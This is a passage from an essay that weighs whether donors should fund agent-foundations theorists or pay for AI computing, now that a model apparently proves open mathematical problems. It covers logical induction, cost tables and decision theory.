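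But a requirement is worth little until someone proves that anything can meet it. De Finetti's rule that no bookmaker should be able to win is just as elegant, but no reasoner with limited computing power can follow it. The proof also shaped the requirement. It is hard to see why anyone would require traders to respond smoothly to prices before trying to prove that suitable prices exist.

The second argument is probably right about how people find good definitions, but it doesn't show that humans need to do the proving. If researchers find definitions by attempting proofs, machines that prove theorems quickly also speed up the search. Someone with a hunch about bookmakers could suggest a rule in the morning, learn by lunchtime that nothing can satisfy it, and spend the afternoon on a weaker one. MIRI's researchers took about three years to get from the start of their technical programme to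 logical induction, and they must have spent some of that time on attempts that a machine could now rule out in hours.

A machine might also have made the final step to logical induction, which came from an attempt to combine two methods that did not fit together. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's paper on the zeta function similarly describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But the model was given a statement to prove, whereas nobody had told Garrabrant and colleagues what a combined theory should achieve.

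### A salary or a computing budget?

Suppose a theorist costs $150,000 a year, the figure used earlier for people who work on agent foundations, and a donor could spend the same sum on computing. Suppose also that each attempt at a problem costs $100 to $1,000 and the model does as well as it did in October.

| What $150,000 buys | At $1,000 an attempt | At $100 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 150 | 1,500 |
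| Problems with progress | 14 | 140 |
| Problems fully solved | 9 | 88 |

Even at the higher price, a theorist who only proved theorems would have to solve nine open problems a year to keep up. Hardly anyone could do that, so a grant for proving theorems others have already stated is now very hard to justify.

These figures leave out the cost of the people who choose the problems and check the answers. If a specialist spends a week on each result, that adds about $3,000. At the lower computing price, that is nearly three times the cost of finding the proof, including all the failed attempts.

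A small field would also run out of problems. OpenAI could try 4,000 because generations of mathematicians had written them down. Suppose agent foundations has 50 that are precise enough for a machine to attempt. Trying them all once would cost between $5,000 and $50,000 and, at October's rate, bring progress on four or five. The donor could pay for longer attempts at the rest, but would soon need new questions more than extra computing power. If a theorist came up with 20 a year, trying them would cost at most $20,000 at these prices. Even then, the theorist's salary would be nearly 90% of the total cost, and it would be worth paying if the questions were good.

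Such a theorist could also do more. If proofs used to take half the year and now take almost no time, the theorist can do twice as much other work, or ten times as much if proofs used to take 90% of the year. Moshkovitz thinks mathematics could become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI can check and carry out. Someone whose main talent was for difficult technical work would gain much less.

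Machines can also use human ideas long after their inventors have stopped using them. A favourite trick of Roman Sauer's was to replace a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer writes that the trick turned up in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that "could not be farther apart". A theorist could therefore be worth funding for methods as well as questions, but only if the methods are public, which excludes MIRI's unpublished work.

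People may not stay ahead of machines at asking good questions. A model can already produce as many questions as anyone wants, and it could learn which ones logicians find interesting from a century of journals. A donor should therefore be more willing to fund a theorist for two years than for ten.

Stopping funding altogether could do harm, though, because theorists have usually learned to recognise a good question by struggling with proofs as students. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that experts expect graduate students to suffer most from the upheaval. If nobody pays for their training, fewer people will be able to judge what the machines produce. That is a good argument for fellowships, including some in logic, but not for choosing agent foundations over other parts of the subject.

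### Questions without a checkable answer

Decision theory may be safer from automation than logic. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) thought that October's system could be a step towards AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a subject where a computer can check the answers. OpenAI had published too little about its methods for Marcus to tell which. If the narrower explanation is right, the same methods will not do much for philosophy. For example, Lean can't settle whether to judge an act or a policy, the question that divides MacAskill and Demski over the bomb case.

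However, machines can check a lot of philosophical work. They can test whether a theory has the consequence a critic describes, or whether five attractive principles contradict one another. Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper made mistakes about the rival theories, among other problems, and an AI reviewer might well have caught those mistakes before the paper went to a journal.

Some questions are in between, such as when two physical processes are running the same procedure. A philosopher could list the verdicts a good answer should give, for example that two FairBots written in different languages should count as similar and that two strangers who happen to choose the same box should not. An AI could then look for a definition that gives them all, or prove that there isn't one. Garrabrant and colleagues had a list like this for logical uncertainty. The philosopher's main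 contribution would be the list, and other philosophers could still reject it.

A question that machines find hard is not necessarily a good one to fund. The lack of a clear test slows people as well as machines, and philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969 without agreeing. A donor who moved money from logic to decision theory only because AI was worse at decision theory would be paying for work whose success neither people nor machines can easily judge.
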